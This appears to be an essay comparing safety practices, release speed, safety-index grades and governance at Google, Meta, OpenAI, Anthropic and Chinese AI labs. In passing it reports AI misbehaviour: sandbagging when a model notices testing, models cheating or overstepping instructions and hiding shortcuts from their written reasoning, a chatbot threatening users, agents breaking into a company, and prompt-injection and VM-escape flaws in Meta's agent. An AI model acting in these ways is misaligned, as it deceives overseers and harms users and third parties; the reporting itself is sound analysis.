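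In February, an employee wrote to an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. Digital Trends reports that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, then overruled a risk evaluation that had found Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. She defended the decision in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, saying that Bard was a preview product and that demos didn't typically go through the usual review. An anonymous Google source in the same article rejected this explanation.

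Google's funding can't explain why it changed its approach, because its advertising business paid for its AI research both before and after the change. Pichai was still chief executive, and the founders had become more involved in response to ChatGPT. Competition is therefore the most convincing explanation.

Keeley described a different process, in which competition left the banks with less to lose, so they took more risk. Google still had its enormous search profits, but a delay now threatened them more than an embarrassing chatbot did. In the waiting formula, V had barely changed but t had risen.

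Google continued to protect its search engine while it rushed to release Bard. It put Bard on a separate website, called it an experiment and first offered it to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain. AI summaries didn't appear in ordinary search results for all American users until May 2024, after a year of testing with volunteers. Some summaries still contained absurd advice, such as putting glue on pizza.

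Microsoft took a bolder approach to search. In February 2023, it built a chatbot based on an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine. Within about ten days, it restricted long conversations because some of the chatbot's replies threatened users or declared love for them. Microsoft could pay damages about as easily as Google could, so Shavell's theory gives little reason to expect a difference between them. But Bing had only a few percent of the search market, so Microsoft had much less to lose if the chatbot put users off. Microsoft may also have moved first simply because OpenAI had given it a better model.

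Google's share price that month is harder to interpret. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advert for Bard included a mistake about a space telescope. Investors may have worried that unreliable AI would damage Google's reputation, or they may equally have concluded that Google was falling behind Microsoft. The first concern would be a reason for Google to slow down, and the second a reason to hurry.

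### Late documents and short tests in 2025

By 2025, labs with and without a platform were publishing some of their safety information late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and opened it to free users of its Gemini app within days. The model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, appeared about three weeks after the release and was only six pages long. Google had publicly committed to reporting on its major models.

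Google said it had tested the model before release and hadn't yet published a card because the release was experimental. Gennai's defence of Bard was similar and had a similar weakness, because large numbers of people used the model despite the experimental label. Google's explanation also didn't cover Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no card even though it had already left the experimental stage.

OpenAI had done something similar a few weeks earlier. It released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2 and published the tool's safety document on February 25. In April, it released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety document because it didn't consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

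A late document is weak evidence of a dangerous release, since a lab may finish its tests on time but write them up slowly. However, outsiders can't check those tests until people are already using the model.

The evidence about OpenAI's testing times is more direct:

| Model | Released | Reported time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months, including changes to the model |
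| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About a week for the main tests of catastrophic risks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers |

The Washington Post reported the GPT-4o figure, and the Financial Times reported the o3 figure. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's process told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days for tests that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing.

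OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could let a lab run the same tests in much less time, so these figures don't measure care precisely. They also don't show how long Google or Meta spent on comparable tests. But automation doesn't help much with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which people sometimes find only after weeks of using a model.

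Pressure to raise money may explain OpenAI's haste, but the timing doesn't fit especially well. OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round less than two weeks before the Financial Times report. Part of the money depended on a corporate reorganisation, so the company still faced some investor pressure, but it didn't need to release o3 that month to stay in business.

Competition fits the evidence better than platform money does. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI had also launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Google was responding to the same rivals, despite its advertising profits.

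Leadership may have mattered too, particularly at Google. In early 2025, Brin told the company's AI researchers that its products had too many filters and that Google "can't keep building nanny products". He had no executive position, but he and Page control a majority of Alphabet's votes, so researchers had good reason to take him seriously. Demis Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" and that the return of both founders had been a great help.

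### Meta's Muse releases in 2026

By early 2026, Meta had spent billions of dollars on its new lab but had not yet released a model from it. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* describes a New York Times report that Meta had postponed the lab's first model from mid-March until at least May. Meta delayed it because it was weaker than the best rival models at reasoning, programming and writing, so the delay isn't evidence of caution about safety.

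Meta launched the model as Muse Spark on April 8, sooner than that report had suggested. The Information wrote that "any meaningful delay would have been a disaster" after so much spending. Meta's shares rose 6.5% that day, although the market was also up strongly. A listed platform company evidently also faces pressure to show progress, even with no funding round to prepare for. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes, so he can ignore that pressure more easily than most chief executives, but he had promised investors results.

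On launch day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) said that the company had tested Muse Spark extensively before deployment, and it introduced a detailed safety report. Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* still described that report as "upcoming". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated April 28, 20 days after the launch. The gaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and deep research were similar.

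The report put the model in Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were added. It says Meta added safeguards and confirmed that they worked before the launch. Meta also limited the model's availability at first, letting outside developers use it only through a private preview (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

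In early September 2026, Meta, a platform company, and OpenAI, a venture-funded lab, both delayed or restricted their riskiest features while releasing the rest. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that the model's strongest reasoning mode would arrive only after more safety testing. Google and Anthropic were also releasing updates at the time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). In the same week, OpenAI said it would limit the most powerful cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to a smaller group of testers.

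In October, Meta released Muse Wonder to developers and coding subscribers first and said that it would reach the Muse assistant later, again starting with subscribers (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). This could also be a sign of caution, but Meta was short of computing capacity for Muse, which was reason enough to start with a small number of paying users.

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on September 8, is stronger evidence of haste. It can read a user's email and act through their accounts. In an April safety report, Meta found that Muse Spark was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Meta treated this as a baseline for future products because Muse Spark couldn't yet act through users' connected accounts. Meta updated its models before launching the agent five months later, so the April results don't show how vulnerable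 it was at launch.

Meta also found serious flaws in the system meant to isolate each user's agent from Meta's own computers. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases. On August 27, less than two weeks before the launch, security teams began an urgent effort to fix the flaws. According to an internal post, the work lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the launch.

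An anonymous Meta source told Koebler that teams had to make the fixes without delaying the launch, which led to "half-baked protections". Koebler points out that a security push like this isn't necessarily unusual before a major launch, and Meta says it is proud of its work to make Muse safe. Outside researchers later found more problems. One flaw could have given an attacker access to the virtual machine running a user's agent, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). Venture-funded labs have serious security incidents too. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

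The soft budget constraint doesn't explain the Muse launch very well. The flaws were serious enough that Zuckerberg was told about them, so the parent company knew about the risk. Fear of losing the market for personal agents is a better explanation. Zuckerberg has long wanted to own the next technology platform, which also kept Reality Labs funded, and that would have made a delay look even worse.

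## What the labs invest in safety

None of the leading labs seems to publish a safety budget, so outsiders have to compare their documents, tests and promises. OpenAI and Anthropic do better than Google and Meta on these measures, but the gap between American and Chinese labs is wider. In China, the only graded platform company scores about the same as one independent lab and better than another. Funding doesn't seem to have a consistent effect on the results.

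### Why nobody knows what labs spend

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on 37 indicators, none of which is a budget. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in teams focused mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only Zhipu, a Chinese lab also known as Z.ai, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size.

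Staff counts also depend on how safety work is defined. Zhipu's team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. Studying whether future models might deceive their developers is a very different job. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 40 study such long-term problems, 60 test models for dangerous abilities, and 100 build filters and watch for abuse. It could truthfully say that 4%, 10% or 20% of its technical staff work on safety.

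Some work belongs to both safety and product development. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model. It became one of the main techniques behind ChatGPT, so its cost could reasonably be counted as either safety or product spending.

Published papers are easier to count, and Google (2025) reported more than 300 on responsibility and safety. But a count treats minor and major papers equally and leaves out unpublished work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying publication of some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Results would be a better measure than effort, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report their scores on responsible-AI benchmarks.

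Large donations don't fill the gap either. In its survey response, OpenAI mentioned a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, but this money isn't part of the lab's own safety budget. It is for curing disease as well as making society more resilient to AI, and the foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion of it in the first year.

### What became of OpenAI's 20% promise

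In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This was one of the most specific promises any lab has made about safety spending. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, led the team.

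The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a share of the computing OpenAI had in 2023, while the total was growing quickly. If the total had tripled every year, the team's share would have fallen as follows:

- at the start: 20%
- after one year: 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7%
- after two years: 20 ÷ 9 = 2.2%
- after three years: 20 ÷ 27 = 0.7%

Fortune reported that the team never received even the original amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

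OpenAI has continued its alignment research. In its 2026 survey response, it listed eight safety teams and projects, including work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and on detecting models that scheme against their developers. But it didn't say how many people do this work or what share of its computing power they use, so outsiders can't tell whether the effort is larger or smaller than what OpenAI promised in 2023.

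### Does a rich parent protect research that earns nothing?

A lot of safety work pays for itself. Businesses won't buy an agent that leaks their data, so any lab that sells to them has a reason to prevent leaks. Funding should matter most for research that no customer pays for, such as work on how to control systems that don't exist yet.

The case for platform money is that a company with large, steady profits can afford such research for years. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, where physicists invented the transistor in 1947, long before anyone could know what it would be worth. Google DeepMind has done some research of this kind. In 2025 it published a 145-page plan for the safety of more capable future AI. The commentary *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* praised the plan's detail and its answers to objections.

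One counterargument is that research without a product is the easiest to cut when executives want products. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the generative AI group. It later cut jobs at FAIR, its long-term research group, while its revenue was growing fast. Meta had plenty of money in both cases and chose to spend it elsewhere.

The same thing happened to the Superalignment team at OpenAI, a venture-funded lab. OpenAI's leaders, like Meta's, had to divide scarce chips and staff between research and products. A rich parent company makes more money available, but it doesn't determine how much goes to research. For safety researchers, it probably matters more whether the lab's leaders think their work is important.

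### How the labs score

The institute bases its grades on public documents and survey answers collected up to June 3, 2026. Seven independent experts gave letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 points and an F as 0. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

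| Group | Lab | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, platform-funded | Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| | Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
| US, venture-funded | Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| | OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Chinese, platform-funded | Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| | Tencent, ByteDance | Not rated | | | |
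| Other Chinese labs | Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| | DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| | Moonshot | Not rated | | | |

The institute chose companies partly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and partly to cover several regions. As a result, the index has no grades for two of the five platform companies, Tencent and ByteDance.

The grades measure what companies disclose as much as what they do. The institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little about good ones, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, which must have made their practices harder to judge. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

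Two of the 37 indicators are open to a stronger objection, because they give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely, and a lab could do excellent safety work and disagree with it. Still, these two indicators are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

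### Separating funding from country

Simply comparing platform-funded labs with all the others would mix up two things, because American and Chinese labs face different laws, customers and expectations about what to publish. Using four groups allows a comparison within each country:

| Average score | Platform-funded | Other labs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 | 2.5 | +0.8 |
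| China | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Each row compares labs in the same country, so the last column is a rough estimate of the effect of funding. The two differences have opposite signs, whereas both would be positive if platform money made labs less careful everywhere. The difference between countries is 0.8 for platform-funded labs and 1.8 for the others, which is at least as large as the difference between funding types.

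The American result rests on only four labs. If funding had no effect and the four scores were in random order, the two venture-funded labs would still take the top two places one time in six. The gap between Google and OpenAI is small, at 0.27 points, or about the difference between a C and a C+. Most of the difference between the two groups' averages comes from Anthropic's high score and Meta's low one. In China, the platform-funded average is Alibaba's score alone.

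Elon Musk's xAI, which investors funded until SpaceX bought it in February 2026, scored 0.65. Counting it as venture-funded would lower the average for American venture-funded labs from 2.5 to 1.9 and shrink that group's lead over Google and Meta from 0.8 to 0.2.

The gap between countries also depends on what the experts graded. The Chinese labs all failed on risk assessment, where the experts looked for published tests of dangerous abilities. On current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and real incidents, Alibaba and Zhipu did better than Meta. The experts found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected and criticised Meta's record on children's safety. The Chinese labs' low overall grades therefore partly reflect missing documents, and their products may not be as far behind as the grades suggest.

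### A second opinion from SaferAI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and covers only safety frameworks. These are documents in which a company sets out how it will identify dangerous abilities in its models, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The researchers, from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

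Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, against 21% for Meta and 20% for Google. The venture-funded labs again scored higher, but this only weakly confirms the earlier result because it covers the same four labs. The assessments also share some material, since the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, although its own experts did the grading.

Stelling and colleagues ranked Meta above Google, the reverse of the institute's order, because they gave credit only for commitments written into a framework. Meta's framework contained more explicit descriptions of how a disaster might happen and fewer noncommittal phrases than Google's. The institute also considered research, testing and other evidence, on which Google is stronger.

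SaferAI's larger sample makes it possible to test whether the pattern extends beyond four labs:

| Type of company | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with large older businesses | Meta 21%, Google 20%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, Naver 10% | 17% |
| Companies that began with venture money | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, xAI 16%, Magic 11%, Cohere 8% | 20% |

Naver is South Korea's main search company, Magic makes coding models and Cohere sells models to businesses. The gap between the averages is now 3 percentage points, down from 13 when the comparison covered only Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The venture-funded companies have both the best and the worst scores, while the scores of companies with older businesses are closer together. That would make sense if a start-up's safety policy depended heavily on its founders.

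Lack of money does not explain most of these low scores well. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 51%, compared with the median of 18%. Some of those practices are cheap. Only Anthropic's framework gave anyone a role like that of a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Google could pay for a risk officer and internal audits with a few minutes' revenue. It scored 11% on risk governance, which includes such practices, and Anthropic scored 49%.

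### What the frameworks commit companies to

All four American labs use capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each lab tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. If a model exceeds a set level, the lab has to add safeguards before it goes further. The frameworks differ more in what they cover and who makes the decision than in this basic approach.

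| Company | Framework | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Covers a wide range of risks | Unclear who can stop a release against executives' wishes |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Describes threats in detail | Keeps thresholds private and gives the board no power over releases |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Combines broad tests with outside testing | Leaders can override the safety advisers |
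| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Names a responsible officer and provides for outside review | No longer promises to pause on its own |
| Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek | None published | | |

The institute's reviewers identified most of these strengths and weaknesses. They say all four American labs share, to some degree, the weakness they found at Anthropic. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if a model became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this happened before governments had replaced voluntary promises with anything durable. Two of these companies have platform profits and two don't, so competition explains the retreat better than funding does.

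Google's framework has grown since its first version in May 2024. By late 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it covered four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, AI that speeds up AI research, and harmful manipulation. It also included an exploratory approach to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

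Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is more than 90 pages long. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card had only six pages, and an expert quoted in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* called it "meager". The new report describes outside testing for each type of misuse and examines whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately did badly. Google concluded that Gemini 4 Argon doesn't significantly speed up AI research from start to finish, though it automates parts of the work.

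Google also assessed whether the model cheats at tasks or oversteps its instructions. A developer can't settle that just by reading a model's written reasoning. If training accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model might stop mentioning them but keep taking them, and a developer who read only the reasoning could think it had become more honest.

A long report can still be hard for outsiders to check. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, sensibly suggests that readers should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. For example, Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, but it keeps its thresholds private, so outsiders can't easily judge how close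 the model came to a different rating.

Some gaps in the labs' published safety documents come to light only when somebody asks. Google told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. The model card didn't mention these changes. OpenAI said that outside safety tests of its latest flagship model had finished only after the model was already in wide use inside the company. A reader of the published documents would probably assume that the final tests covered the released model and that outside tests finished before wide internal use, though neither answer proves that a model was dangerous.

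The Chinese labs have mostly made pledges. Zhipu promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework, but hasn't. It told the institute that it has an internal plan for controlling advanced AI and hasn't published it because the field is changing quickly. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign the Seoul commitments. All three signed a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024, but the institute's reviewers gave such pledges little credit because their wording is so general. Alibaba has safety staff in its Qwen team and its wider security department, and the reviewers thought it was more open than other Chinese labs about its models' tendency to misbehave.

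Tencent and ByteDance are harder to judge because neither appears in SaferAI's assessment or in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford-led project that scored 13 companies, including Alibaba, on what they disclose. Their absence isn't evidence that they do little on safety, but it means the comparison of funding types in China depends on a single platform company.

### Founders, regulators and other explanations

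Differences within each group are nearly as large as those between the groups. Google scores 0.7 points above Meta in the institute's index, although advertising is the largest source of income for both. The views of the people in charge may explain part of the gap. DeepMind's founders worried about advanced AI from the start and negotiated an ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years, dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

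Founders' beliefs could also explain why venture-funded labs vary so much. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Anthropic has the highest grade. The French start-up Mistral, whose leaders often play down extreme risks, has the lowest, at 0.33. But stated beliefs aren't enough to ensure that a lab invests in safety. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, yet reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

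Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed labs' poor grades on a lack of regulation. Although regulation can't easily explain why Google does better than Meta under the same American laws, it could explain much of the gap between countries. Under a California law, large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. European rules also call for a framework, but developers can submit it to regulators privately. The American labs published fuller frameworks as the deadlines for complying with American and European rules approached.

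Chinese rules put more weight on dealing directly with the government. Companies have to pass a security assessment before offering many public chatbots, and outsiders don't see most of what they submit. Zhipu told the institute that it has a written policy requiring it to alert a regulator if tests show a model poses an unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had no such written requirement. The institute gives its experts a guide to Chinese regulation so they can allow for these differences, but they can't grade documents they haven't seen.

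Following the same lab over time avoids some of these problems, because its country and founders stay the same. Meta scored 1.10 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and 1.32 seven months later, after releasing a more detailed framework. Advertising still paid for its lab. Over the same period, xAI gained a rich parent company and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, but it also stopped answering the survey. More cases like these would be better evidence about funding than another comparison of averages, particularly if labs published their safety staff and computing every year under the same definitions.

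## Who can hold a platform's lab to account

Founders control most of the votes at Google and Meta, so other shareholders can object to what an AI lab does but can't replace the people responsible. Courts and governments have more power, because they can fine a company or order it to change its products. OpenAI and Anthropic have special bodies to protect their public missions, but OpenAI's board lost its one serious dispute with the chief executive.

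### How 13% of a company can outvote the other 87%

Most listed companies give every share one vote. A dual-class company also has shares with extra votes, which the founders usually keep. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder owns 13 that carry ten votes each, and other investors own 87 that carry one vote each:

- founder's votes: 13 × 10 = 130
- other investors' votes: 87 × 1 = 87
- founder's share of the vote: 130 ÷ 217 = 60%

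Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, puts Mark Zuckerberg's stake at about 13.4% of Meta and 60.6% of the votes, enough to choose every director himself. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, keeps a majority of the votes until the stake falls to one eleventh of the company, or about 9%.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin can together outvote all of Alphabet's other shareholders. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), Page held 27.4% of the votes in April and Brin held 25.3%. If they disagreed, other shareholders could decide the result. Class C shares, which make up 45% of Alphabet's stock, carry no votes.

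Selling new shares normally weakens a founder's control. In the invented company, the founder loses the majority once the company sells 43 more one-vote shares, because other investors then also have 130 votes. A platform that needs outside money for AI might therefore have to accept more outside control. It can avoid this by selling non-voting shares. If the invented company sold 100 of those instead, the founder would own only 6.5% of it but still have 60% of the votes.

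Alphabet's share sale in June 2026 included non-voting shares. In the prospectus, Alphabet expected its ten-vote shares to carry 58.83% of the votes after the sale, down from 58.93% in April.

Meta also plans to create non-voting shares. It could use them to pay staff, buy companies or raise cash without reducing Zuckerberg's control (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). But according to Gerut, Meta could have sold about $700 billion of voting shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority, so it didn't need the new class to pay for AI any time soon. Zuckerberg benefits more immediately, because he could sell some of the new shares to pay a proposed California wealth tax and keep his votes.

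Two union funds and two individual investors sued in Delaware to stop the plan before the new shares start trading in January 2027. According to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026), they claim that Zuckerberg "bullied" the three directors who negotiated with him. They say he threatened to block any new voting shares issued to pay for Meta's plans. If so, he used the company's need for money as leverage over directors who were supposed to protect other investors. The directors did resist his first request for 20 new shares for each existing one, which they called "excessive", and eventually agreed to one.

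A similar lawsuit has worked before. Facebook proposed non-voting shares in 2016 and dropped the plan in 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify in a lawsuit over it.

### How shareholders voted on AI

Shareholders of both companies voted on AI proposals in 2026. Neither company publishes results by share class, so the last column below is an estimate. It assumes that Zuckerberg at Meta and all holders of ten-vote shares at Alphabet voted as their boards recommended.

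| Company | Proposal | Support, all votes | Estimated support without those shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI and water use | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Alphabet | One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
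| Meta | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta | End the dual-class structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |

The newsletter writer corpgov made the Meta estimates in *Meta AGM Results*, using the vote counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

Without the founders' votes, the proposals on equal voting would have passed, but every AI proposal would still have failed, so founder control isn't the main reason shareholders haven't imposed more oversight on the labs. Most of the AI proposals asked only for a report, and none would have limited what a lab could build. Investors can also protest by selling their shares, but Alphabet kept its spending plans on the day its shares fell sharply.

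The Alphabet estimates may be too high, because directors and executives own only 92% of the ten-vote shares. If all the other owners of those shares had backed the proposal on AI data, support among one-vote shareholders would have been 21%, not the estimated 38%. Publishing the results by share class would remove the doubt. Railpen, a British pension investor, argued for this at Meta in *Pre-declaration* (2026), and corpgov estimates that 65% of votes other than Zuckerberg's supported it.

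Shareholders have achieved more through lawsuits than through votes. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* records that supporters of the proposal on the audit committee argued that formal AI oversight would make harm less likely and cheaper to put right. Alphabet replied that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The committee met only once that year. Alphabet had agreed to set it up, and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years, to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its competition record.

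Meta also notified its shareholders of a settlement in a suit that accused its directors of failing to protect users' privacy. The defendants agreed to pay the company $190 million. That was far less than the roughly $8 billion the shareholders had sought, but Zuckerberg could not vote the settlement down.

### Control of the Chinese platforms

Alibaba has one class of shares with one vote each, but a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership can nominate up to a simple majority of the board. The Hong Kong stock exchange's rules treat this as a form of unequal voting, and Alibaba warns investors about it at the top of its results. Shareholders can reject a nominee, but the Partnership can then appoint somebody else until the next annual meeting. Shareholders can take the nomination right away only with 95% of the votes cast. Six of Alibaba's ten directors were independent in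 August 2026, so the Partnership doesn't seem to be using its right in full.

Tencent also has one vote per share, and no shareholder holds a majority. Prosus, an investment group listed in Amsterdam, owns a little under a quarter of the company, and the founder Ma Huateng owns about 8%. Outside shareholders could in principle outvote Tencent's management, which they couldn't do at Meta or Alphabet.

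ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, owns about a fifth of the company and has more than half the votes, according to press reports. The company isn't publicly traded, so outsiders don't see how its investors vote or what they ask.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders wanted Google's money without giving Google full control. Around the time of the sale in 2014, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, citing a report in the Economist's magazine 1843, says the contract stopped Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) that DeepMind built. Google and DeepMind never published the names of the board's members.

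DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. They proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They reasoned that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in April 2021, pointing to the money it had put into the lab, according to The Verge's article *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. A review board staffed mostly by Google executives would oversee DeepMind's ethics.

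DeepMind had little bargaining power because nearly all its income came from other Alphabet companies. An independent DeepMind would have needed another investor, who would probably also have wanted some control. The founders could have left, but the lab's research and computers belonged to Google.

The lab has since moved further into the parent company. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive and became Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice-president who reports to Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab lost some independence when it lost the post of chief executive, and one called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. Google said Hassabis was taking on an expanded role. Google's leaders now have one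 fewer person with the standing to refuse them, though the change doesn't show that the lab has become less careful.

Google's money has given DeepMind some freedom from commercial pressure, but only for as long as Google's executives agree with Hassabis. He said early in 2026 that he felt no immediate need to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money through adverts, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

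### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic did any better

On paper, OpenAI has what DeepMind's founders wanted. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the foundation's safety committee can block a model's release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge the reorganisation, obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission on safety questions.

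But almost the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's board, so directors who had approved a risky release would largely be supervising themselves. The foundation also owned about 26% of the company when the new structure began, a stake that would be worth about $190 billion at the $730 billion valuation in OpenAI's next funding round. If a long safety delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would have $19 billion less for its charitable work.

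Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids that conflict because its trustees own no shares in the company. Anthropic gave them the power to choose some of its directors, and over time a majority. But the trustees can't stop a release themselves and have to rely on the directors they choose. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's founders now control the company through a special share, and nobody knows who would win if the trustees opposed them on something important.

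OpenAI's crisis in 2023 is the best evidence of how such a dispute might end. The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but it couldn't make the dismissal last. A legal right to overrule executives gives a board much less power if staff and funders side with the executives.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. People harmed by a model can't sue under this law unless they hold such a stake.

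### What investors can find out

Defenders of the platforms argue that stock market investors watch Alphabet and Meta more closely than anyone watches a private start-up. They have a good case on finances. Alphabet and Meta publish results every quarter, hire outside auditors and take questions from analysts, while much of what the public knows about OpenAI's and ByteDance's accounts comes from leaks.

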